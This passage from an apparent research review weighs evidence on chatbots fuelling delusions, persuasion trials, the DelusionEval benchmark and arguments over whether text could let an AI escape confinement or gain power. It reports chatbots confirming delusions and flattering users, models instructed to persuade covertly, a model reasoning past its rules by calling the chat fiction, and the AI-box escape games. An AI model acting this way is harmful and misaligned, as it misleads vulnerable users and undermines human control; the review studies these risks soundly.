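Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied what Claude wrote as well as what users did. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

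They looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation left someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that did not reflect their own values. In 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, they found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In 0.048%, or about 720, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one.

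The summaries include drastic acts that never led to a court case or a newspaper report. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe in things such as coordinated police surveillance. Some sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In another group of about 50, users sent a partner, an ex or a relative messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many immediately regretted it and felt the words had not been their own.

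Claude validated false beliefs that users already held far more often than it invented them, and the users then built on its replies. This is the best evidence from ordinary use that chatbots usually reinforce false beliefs rather than create them, since nobody selected these conversations for having ended badly. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, so a company that trained on these ratings could make the problem worse.

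The percentages are less certain than the pattern. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-step scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one step whenever the human rating was "none", "mild" or "moderate". If the model wrongly flagged a distorted belief in one conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would account for the whole 0.048%.

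The researchers think this figure is more likely too low, because people can act on a chatbot's advice without returning to report it. They could also see only single conversations, so a delusion that grew over several weeks might have looked mild in each one. The distorted beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, and the term "distorted belief" does not mean psychosis.

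### A survey of people's friends

For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed 4,156 readers without telling them the subject beforehand. He asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends as close. He assumed that this came to about 150 people per reader, or 623,400 in total. The readers reported 77 cases, about one in 8,000 people. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

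Readers described 60 of the cases clearly enough for him to sort. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness. Another 19 had a serious risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories, and 16 had picked up odd ideas but were otherwise mostly normal. Only six had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor. Counting only people like these six, he estimated one case per 100,000 people a year.

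To check the method, he also asked how many people close to the readers were identical twins or were called Michael, and the answers came near the true rates. This tests whether people can count their acquaintances, but far fewer people know whether a friend has delusions than know the friend's name. If each reader would have noticed psychosis in only 15 people instead of 150, the same 77 cases would imply about one in 800. The stricter estimate is even less reliable because it rests on an average of six cases per survey, and chance alone could easily produce two or twelve.

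Alexander presents his figures as order-of-magnitude guesses, and they are useful as rough estimates. Alexander and Bergson et al. both found that about one case in ten involved someone apparently healthy beforehand. The agreement is encouraging because their methods were very different, but both relied on what a friend or a doctor happened to know about the person's past.

Some of the estimates look alike only by accident:

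| Source | What it counts | Out of | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential for distorting reality | Claude conversations | About one week | 0.076% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen | Mental health patients | More than three years | 0.013% |
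| Astral Codex Ten | AI psychosis that a reader noticed | People close to readers | About a year | 0.01% |

Bergson and colleagues mistakenly write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures. Their figure covers three years and counts patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to have worsened, while OpenAI's figures cover a single week and count users with possible symptoms from any cause.

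### Suicides that would have happened anyway

For suicide, a simple calculation shows how little a collection of cases can establish. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If these users died by suicide at the worldwide rate, and chatbots had no effect at all, the expected number of deaths in a year would be

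1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000.

That is about 2,000 a week. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT in their last few days, and some would have talked to it about dying. So even with a harmless chatbot, we should expect many deaths each week to come soon after a chat.

If chatbots raised the risk of suicide by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year, but nobody could detect the increase by collecting cases. The coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco numbered 33 in December 2026. Even if all of them concerned suicides from the same year, they would amount to 0.03% of the expected deaths. Chatbots could also be preventing 1,080 deaths a year by directing people to help, and that would be just as hard to detect.

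The expected number of deaths is too uncertain for such a difference to show. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and wealth. If their true rate without chatbots were 9.1 per 100,000 instead of 9, the expected number would rise by 1,200, which is more than the effect in question.

Base rates weaken arguments that rest on the number of cases or on their timing. They matter much less when a chat log includes a specific detail, such as the truck that Jonathan Gavalas allegedly waited for near Miami airport.

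### The cases nobody records

The small number of harms in the records doesn't show that harm is rare. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, though some of the surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. If a quarter of the Danish patients had done so, that would be about 13,500 people, but the researchers found mentions of chatbots in the records of only 126. The true number was probably lower than 13,500, since the records begin before ChatGPT's release, but the notes must have missed most of the use.

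A doctor is much more likely to hear about ChatGPT from a patient who thinks it has been sending him messages than from one who used it to plan meals, so multiplying the 38 harmed patients by a hundred to account for unrecorded cases would be wrong. The share of harm that went unrecorded could be anywhere from modest to very large.

Doctors miss cases mainly because they don't ask. The Danish man told emergency staff that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody followed this up. The connection emerged about six months after he left hospital, when he read a newspaper article about such delusions and contacted the journalist. A psychiatrist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* had only recently begun asking his psychosis patients about chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that a patient who admits to using a chatbot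 may still not tell the doctor what was said in the conversations.

Delusions also make cases harder to find, because people in the middle of one often don't recognise it. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, relatives and others described this loss of insight 38 percentage points more often than users did. People who live alone may have nobody to notice the change.

Recorded cases will rise as doctors become more aware of the problem, even if nothing else changes. Østergaard's team found a clear increase over time, which he attributes partly to this growing awareness. Trends in medical notes are therefore a poor guide to whether newer chatbots are safer.

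### Separating cause from coincidence

Comparing heavy users with everyone else would not show whether chatbots cause psychosis. In a 2026 survey of 1,003 young Americans, those at higher risk of psychosis used AI more intensively, according to The Savvy Gamer's *Is AI Causing Psychosis?*. Heavy users would therefore have more psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. Researchers would have to recruit people before they became ill and regularly measure their sleep, drug use, early symptoms and chatbot use. If long nights of chatting usually came before the first symptoms, the case for a causal effect would be stronger. If the symptoms came first, the chatting would look more like a result of the illness, as the showers were for Sarma's patient.

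UCSF and Stanford University planned a study for 2026 that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison should reveal much more about timing than either record alone. But to learn which replies are dangerous, the researchers would also need a comparison group of similar users who stayed well, which Moore and colleagues' study lacked.

Changes to the chatbots offer another way to test whether they make people ill. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for ChatGPT users on a single day in August 2025, and the date did not depend on any user's state of mind. If GPT-4o was making people ill, psychiatric admissions should have fallen soon afterwards among its heaviest users, compared with people who rarely used it. Morrin and colleagues call for monitoring that relates harm to model releases and updates. The main difficulty is that other things change at the same time, including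 press coverage and what doctors ask their patients.

A randomised trial avoids this difficulty. It would be unethical to give vulnerable people a chatbot designed to flatter them. But a company that has developed a new safeguard could give it to a randomly chosen half of its users first, and independent researchers could compare the two halves' hospital and death records, with the users' consent. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

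n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks in the two groups. The constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance. At nine suicides per 100,000, detecting a 10% difference in risk would take about 18 million people in each group. Detecting a 1% difference would take about 1.75 billion, more than all of ChatGPT's weekly users.

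No hospital could run a trial with even 18 million people in each group, though OpenAI has enough users to do it. Smaller trials would have to measure something more common than suicide, such as lost sleep, emergency visits or how firmly people hold a false belief.

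## Experiments on whether conversation with AI changes what people do

A trial of whether chatbots cause suicides would need millions of people, but a few hundred or a few thousand are enough to study more common choices. These trials randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation, a neutral one, or none. The comparison group shows what people would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe for Allan Brooks or Jonathan Gavalas. Most early trials measured opinions. Trials that record what people do are newer, and their results cannot simply be inferred from the earlier ones.

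### Changed opinions

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises two large studies. In the first, published in Nature, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by ten points or more, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on it. These experiments measured stated preferences rather than votes, because ballots are secret.

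For a study in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues collected more than 91,000 conversations between 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, covering 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model increased its effect on opinions by about 1.6 percentage points. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 50% more effective. The most persuasive version, which combined every technique, shifted opinions by 16 points on average and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start.

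The same techniques made the chatbot less accurate. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set chatbots against elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The chatbots moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

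The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true. The chatbots made about 37 at their fastest, and a model made to produce that many will probably run out of good ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Brooks also had difficulty recognizing false claims when ChatGPT explained its cryptography to him, though his conversation lasted three weeks and those in the experiment lasted a quarter of an hour.

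When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after a single conversation, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the effect on attitudes to immigration remained after five weeks, and that a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his students worked as well as the chatbot. They point out that a campaign must first get voters to talk to a chatbot, and that it can currently reach large numbers much more easily with advertisements.

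### Petitions and donations

People can change their answers on a questionnaire without changing what they do, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether participants signed real petitions. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most of them, the model had instructions to persuade them to sign a petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, without revealing this purpose. The others discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by going to a separate website, entering their name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the campaign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

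The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the campaign's organisation about eight pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. The weakest result came from the most tedious task, in which people could raise money by clicking up to 100 times. The conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

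The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. These figures are weak evidence by themselves, because with only 15 data points a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce a result near zero. A direct comparison of strategies is more convincing, because telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a model free to combine all the strategies.

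Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The chatbot therefore increased signing mainly by getting people to act on a view they already held. This is reinforcement, the role that chatbots most often seem to have played in the court cases and chat logs.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found a similar gap between changing beliefs and changing actions. Chatbots explicitly instructed to manipulate made people more likely to reverse a belief about public policy, finance or health, but clearly affected what people did with money only in finance.

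In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared a chatbot, Claude Opus 4.6, with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the chatbot raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, which probably put them at a disadvantage. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

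### Choosing a book and sharing a prize

Shopping is a better test of whether a chatbot can give people an aim they did not have. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive. A random fifth of the catalogue was "sponsored". When an ordinary search page ranked these books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When a warning and a "Sponsored" label were added, the share was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, only 40.7% chose a sponsored book, but people identified the promoted books even less often.

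Few participants can have arrived wanting one of those books, so in most of the extra cases the choice came from the chatbot. But they had come to choose a book anyway, and they did not value their choices highly. Only about a third kept the book when the researchers offered a dollar instead. Steering people between options they barely care about is much easier than persuading them to take on a mission.

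A chatbot that only advises may have no such effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People who first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. The differences were not statistically significant. With only about 140 people in each group, the results are consistent with the chatbot lowering donations by up to about £10 or raising them by up to about £1.

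People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, which makes the result more surprising. The researchers attribute the result to the chatbot adapting to the people it advised. When they put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with people who wanted to keep some of the money, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

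The persuasive chatbots in the other trials had instructions to pursue a goal, and this one did not. That probably explains much of the difference in results, although the stakes and the charities differed too. As far as anyone knows, nobody instructed ChatGPT to persuade Brooks of anything. Trials with a persuasive prompt show what a model can do when a person gives it a goal, so they are poor evidence that a chatbot without such instructions will push its users in a particular direction.

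### Following personal advice

Many of the drastic acts in these cases were personal decisions about work, medication or relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a study of everyday decisions of this kind with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies.

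The first figure has alarmed people more than it should, since it doesn't measure how many people acted because of the chatbot. Someone who already intended to see a doctor would count as having followed the chatbot's advice to see one. The comparison group doesn't solve this, because its members received different advice about a different subject. People may also misremember what they did, or say what they think the researchers hope to hear.

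More worryingly, people were not much more careful when the advice mattered more. Among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it, and the rate was also above 60% for the advice that an automatic grader rated as highest-stakes. However, few of these people faced anything like a crisis. Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect is small, but it is better evidence of causation than the headline figure because the information was assigned to conversations at random. ChatGPT's memory can hold far more about a regular user than the questionnaire answers in this trial contained.

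In the long run, the advice made people feel neither better nor measurably worse than a chat about hobbies did. By the second session, roughly 6% to 8% of people in every group, including the hobbies group, had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the usual threshold for concern. Without a comparison group, each of these people could have looked like someone a chatbot had harmed.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial in medical care that is relevant to the users who stopped taking prescribed drugs. Patients randomly offered a chatbot said they were less inclined to follow medical advice than other patients did, and their doctors also considered them less compliant, though a lower intention to comply falls short of stopping a treatment.

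### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's agreement changes what people intend to do. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half had a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour and half had one that disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour was endorsed were 25% more convinced that they had been right, and their stated willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 10% lower. In the other two experiments, which used imaginary conflicts, it was 28% and 21% lower.

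The researchers also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. Writing such a message is closer to an observed act than giving a rating on a scale, but an apology in an experiment has few consequences, especially when the other person is imaginary.

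These experiments had no neutral chatbot because, the researchers say, people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a reasonable explanation, but without a neutral chatbot the results cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. If most people would have stayed stubborn anyway, much of the difference between the groups may have come from the disapproving chatbot persuading some of them to apologise. That would suggest that a chatbot that disagreed with Stein-Erik Soelberg about his mother could have done some good, even if the one that agreed with him did not make him much more certain.

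People trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them rate the reply lower but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. A notice like the one in Thongbue Wongbandue's chat may therefore offer little protection, even to readers who understand it.

### Testing the chatbot instead of the person

Researchers can also use simulated users to examine only how a chatbot replies to someone with a growing delusion. According to Moore and colleagues, Au Yeung and colleagues did this, and many of the models they tested confirmed the delusions. Simulations put nobody at risk and give every model the same test, but invented delusions may be tidier than real ones, which depend on the details of a person's life.

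DelusionEval, the August 2026 test by Moore and colleagues, uses real conversations instead. It has 677 test histories drawn from 589 stretches of conversation, some of which are used to test more than one kind of behaviour. Each history has up to 20 messages. The model under test replies to the user's first message, and another model grades the reply for behaviour such as endorsing a delusion or encouraging violence. The software then replaces that reply with the original chatbot's, adds the user's next message and asks for another reply, repeating this until the history ends.

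| Model | Delusional replies | Replies that facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |

The percentages are high partly because the researchers picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. This selection also makes the first row a poor baseline. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet the rate of delusional replies fell by 36 points when it replied again. About half of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement over the original conversations could come from the selection. Its improvement over GPT-4o's new replies is a fairer measure and is still large. The original chatbots may also have had memories and hidden instructions that the test leaves out. If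 so, the test makes all the models look somewhat safer than they are in use.

Larger models are not consistently safer. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed or encouraged a close relationship with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% compared with 13.6%). The small model Qwen3.5-9B gave few delusional replies, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies where this was relevant, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

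Letting a model reason before it answered made little difference. Records of a larger Qwen model's reasoning show how it could set aside its rules by treating the conversation as fiction. In one, it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive. Longer conversations affected more than the replies about self-harm. Each additional 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount, even after the researchers allowed for the original chatbot's behavior.

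The most recent models in the test include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their makers have since released others. The test also cannot show how a conversation would have continued after a different reply. If GPT-5.4 had corrected Brooks's first claim about pi, his later messages would have differed from the recorded ones. A single sceptical reply early on might have prevented weeks of bad ones, or he might have argued with the model until it agreed with him.

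### From small acts to drastic ones

All the acts in the trials with people were small, and researchers observed only some of them.

| Study | Act | How the researchers knew | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Signing a real petition | Observed | A little time, a name and an email address |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, canvassers | Giving to charity | Observed | At most £1 |
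| Salvi and colleagues | Choosing a free e-book | Observed | At most the value of another book |
| Maier and colleagues | Sharing a lottery prize | Observed | Up to £97, but only for a winner |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Following personal advice | Self-reported | Varied, usually small |
| Cheng and colleagues | Repairing a conflict | Stated intention | None |

Researchers deliberately avoid experiments on drastic acts. Research on people normally requires approval from an ethics committee and the participants' informed consent. No committee should allow researchers to try to talk a random half of their volunteers into leaving a marriage or attacking someone, and a person experiencing psychosis may be unable to consent. Even milder experiments are difficult. Luettgau and colleagues write that deliberately varying the stakes of the advice would be "ethically very challenging". In the preprint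 of their sycophancy study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they chose fairly minor conflicts to limit distress.

The precautions also exclude some of the replies that researchers would want to study. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. The trial therefore shows how people respond to mostly sensible advice, while the lawsuits are about replies that such a filter should have caught.

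The trials do establish that text from a chatbot can cause people to act, since chance decided who received it. How far this extends to drastic acts depends on how many people are already close to doing them. Suppose that people's inclination to do something follows a bell curve, that they act when it passes a threshold t, and that a conversation raises everyone's inclination by d, with both measured in standard deviations. The share who act is then

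P = 1 − Φ(t − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Let d be 0.5. If half of people would sign a petition anyway, t is 0, and the conversation raises the share from 50% to 69%, an effect about as large as the one in the second petition experiment. For a drastic act with t at 4, the same push raises the share from about 3 in 100,000 to about 23 in 100,000.

In this invented example, the conversation makes the drastic act seven times as common, but a trial with 10,000 people in each group would probably produce only about two cases in the conversation group and none in the other. A conversation that has a large effect on petition signing could therefore also have an effect on drastic acts that is tiny for the average person and undetectable in any trial so far, but serious across a billion users. It could equally have no effect on drastic acts, because people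 have strong reasons not to hurt anyone or abandon their families, and a few minutes of argument may not weaken those reasons. The clicking task and the lottery prize give some reason to expect the effect to shrink as an act demands more of people.

The trials differ from the cases in ways that could make a chatbot's influence either stronger or weaker. Participants were paid for their attention, knew they were in a study, and may have assumed that the people running it wouldn't let them come to harm, which could make them more compliant than people using a chatbot at home. But they typically spoke to an unfamiliar chatbot for only about four to 20 minutes. Brooks talked to his for three weeks, so the conversations could renew any effect every day before it faded.

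Repeated use can also change whom people turn to for advice. After a week of asking chatbots for advice, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) felt more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert, and with two of the three versions of the chatbot they had become less comfortable asking people. A week is short, and the comfort was self-reported. But someone who stops consulting other people no longer hears the doubts that might have kept him from acting, and a trial of a single conversation cannot measure that effect.

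## What the cases imply for the claim that text gives an AI power

The trials show that text from a chatbot can get people to sign a petition or pick a particular book. People who think a text-only channel would be enough for a dangerous AI have much larger effects in mind. The size of the effects they claim has changed over the years, beginning with a claim that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made in 2002.

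### The guard at the terminal

Some people proposed keeping a new AI on sealed hardware, where it could communicate only with its programmers until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI much more intelligent than humans would persuade someone to let it out. He made what he called the "very strong claim" that such an AI "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

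Yudkowsky offered to test this with people who could not imagine being persuaded. He played the AI in a private chat, and a volunteer played the guard, who had to keep talking for at least two hours. He could promise the guard anything within the story, but he could not offer the volunteer real money or favours. Tricking the volunteer into typing the words of release did not count. Both of the people who played against him in 2002 let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums and lost two of them.

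Yudkowsky keeps the conversations secret and calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The volunteers knew that no real AI would escape, and giving in meant losing only the $10 or $20 he would have paid them for holding out. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game in which the guard played to win and still gave in, but the two players lived together. Real prisoners are often as clever as their guards, yet they rarely talk their way out.

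The guard in these games was a specific person who had decided in advance to refuse. Yudkowsky mentioned that a real AI might escape from a badly secured building by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", but he left this out of the test because it was not the claim in dispute. The people in the chatbot cases resemble the janitor much more than the guard, because nobody had warned them and the chatbot did not have to persuade any particular one of them.

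By 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were making a broader argument. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online companion to their book, they write that an AI could get help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking". They compare such an AI to a crime boss who runs an empire from prison. They expect it to have access to the internet and perhaps robots, though they suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

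Other descriptions of advanced AI also go well beyond text. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, includes "taking or giving directions to humans" in the abilities of the powerful AI he expects, along with ordering materials and controlling laboratory equipment. A text-only channel is therefore the most restricted case. If text turned out to be too weak to give an AI power, a system that could also spend money might still gain it.

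### What Yudkowsky and Soares take from the cases

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chatbot cases mainly to argue that training gives a model tendencies nobody intended, rather than to prove how persuasive AI already is. Their main evidence is that chatbots fed people's delusions although the developers were trying to stop it. The chatbots could also explain why such behaviour was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think a far more powerful system would also have unintended tendencies.

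On persuasion, they claim only that the cases provide "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AIs might manipulate healthy people. That description is accurate, because they rely on press stories about users with no known history of mental illness, and the hospital records from Vanderbilt contained few such people.

They also write that chatbots do not appear to be strategic. They point out that if ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager "wrapped around its finger", it does not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to talk to ChatGPT. A system that was trying to get money, or even just more conversations of this kind, would have an obvious reason to use him.

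Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) to using these cases as evidence of alien motives. They argue that the harmful behaviours are rare and "distinctly human, not alien". They are right that people also flatter each other and play along with fantasies, and a model trained on human writing could have picked this up without any strange drive of its own. But human behaviour can still be dangerous in a powerful system. One reader of their essay remarked that a single human who became superintelligent might well be a disaster too.

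Barnett and colleagues also complain that the theory can accommodate any result. The history of the delusion problem gives them some support. Yudkowsky and Soares cited the companies' failure to fix it as evidence for their view, but they also expected that the companies would eventually suppress most of it. In the DelusionEval tests, GPT-5.4 later gave far fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted this decline, so it doesn't refute their theory, but it should count at least a little against the theory if the problem's persistence counted in favour.

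None of this settles how much an AI could do with text. How alien a model's motives are doesn't determine how much influence it has. Lawfare's review of the book likewise treats the difficulty of aligning an AI and its chances of overthrowing humanity as separate questions, both still open.

### "Words don't work that way"

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that text could be so powerful. In a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky, he accepted some of the premises, including that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016). But he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

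The cases don't contradict Caplan, because Adam Raine, Sewell Setzer and the Belgian man known as Pierre had talked to chatbots for weeks or months, and all three had told a chatbot they were thinking of dying. But Caplan chose an extremely hard test, in which an AI has ten words to persuade an unwilling man to kill himself, the act he has most reason to refuse. An AI could fail that test every time and still persuade many people to do things they were less opposed to.

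Wiblin accepted Caplan's point about words and argued instead that even AIs no more capable than people could be copied until they greatly outnumbered us. Caplan answered that this would not worry him as long as humans had programmed them to serve human ends. When Wiblin asked him to imagine machines that acted as independently as employees do, Caplan said he would be at least moderately more worried and asked whether anyone could switch them off. So his confidence depends a good deal on people keeping control of AI, and only partly on the weakness of words.

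Another sceptical argument is that intelligence cannot fully make up for a narrow channel of communication. A chess program that could beat any human might still lose to a mediocre player if it started with half its pieces. A text-only AI has a similar handicap because it can send only words and knows only what the person types. It cannot see that he is tired or lying, or that his sister has just walked in. People also often persuade each other by offering money, a job or company in return for help, and the AI has none of these to offer.

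How much this matters depends on how persuasive the AI is supposed to be. In the trials, chatbots were already at least as persuasive as skilled professionals when both had to type. Matching history's most charismatic leaders would be a much bigger step, and many of those leaders also had discontented audiences and an organisation to spread their message. The claim that an AI could make anyone do anything is stronger still, since even hypnotists generally need a willing subject, and it is the only one of the three that Caplan's ten words would test.

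*Risks from AI persuasion*, a post from the time of GPT-3, argues that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate on important matters in short conversations with strangers they don't trust. Its main exception is long companionship, since a spouse can change someone's views over the years and a companion chatbot might do the same. This fits the cases fairly well. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for three weeks, and Jonathan Gavalas talked to Gemini for about seven. Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet a chatbot after a conversation of only about a thousand words, but he was prone to confusion and the chatbot had told him a simple lie about where it lived.

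### From a message to an act

To infer from these cases that text gives an AI power, one must show that text leads to physical acts, that the AI can choose both the act and the person, that it succeeds reliably, and that the acts add up to lasting power.

The cases show that text can lead to a physical act. A judge found that Jaswant Singh Chail gave up his attack because he remembered a chatbot's words, and the petition trials support the same conclusion. A false message doesn't need to be very sophisticated to have this effect. Yudkowsky and Soares mention hundreds of people who turned up for a Halloween parade that existed only in a language model's text. They didn't have to be delusional to go, because parades are common and walking into town to look takes little effort.

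Whether the AI can choose the act depends on what "choose" means. Sometimes the act appears first in the chatbot's text, as Gavalas's mission allegedly did. In the book-buying trial, the chatbot steered people towards particular titles, but the researchers had told it which ones. In a stronger sense, a system chooses an act because the result would be useful to it, and the cases offer almost no evidence of this. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that he was helping to free it, but the robot in the story did not exist, so there was no real plan to obtain one.

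A reader of *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* compares a frightening chatbot to a Ouija board. People can work themselves into a terrible state over messages that nobody meant, and then believe the board is malicious. The comparison works well for conversations in which the user supplied most of the story. It works less well for Wongbandue, because the chatbot gave him a street address he had not made up. But a chatbot can invent an address without having a purpose for the visit.

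### Someone, or a chosen person

An AI with many users is more likely to persuade at least one of them than to persuade the specific person whose help it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million would act on a particular false story. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so 1,200 of them would act on it. But if an AI needed the help of one named official, the chance that this official would act on the story would still be one in a million.

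There may be several people who would do equally well. If a share s of people would act on the story, and k people hold a suitable position, the chance that at least one of them would act is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k,

assuming that they are no more or less susceptible than anyone else and that their responses are independent. The figures below, also invented, use 1,000 suitable people.

| Share who would act | Number among 1.2 billion users | Chance for one named official | Chance for at least one of 1,000 |
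|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 12 million | 1% | Over 99.9% |

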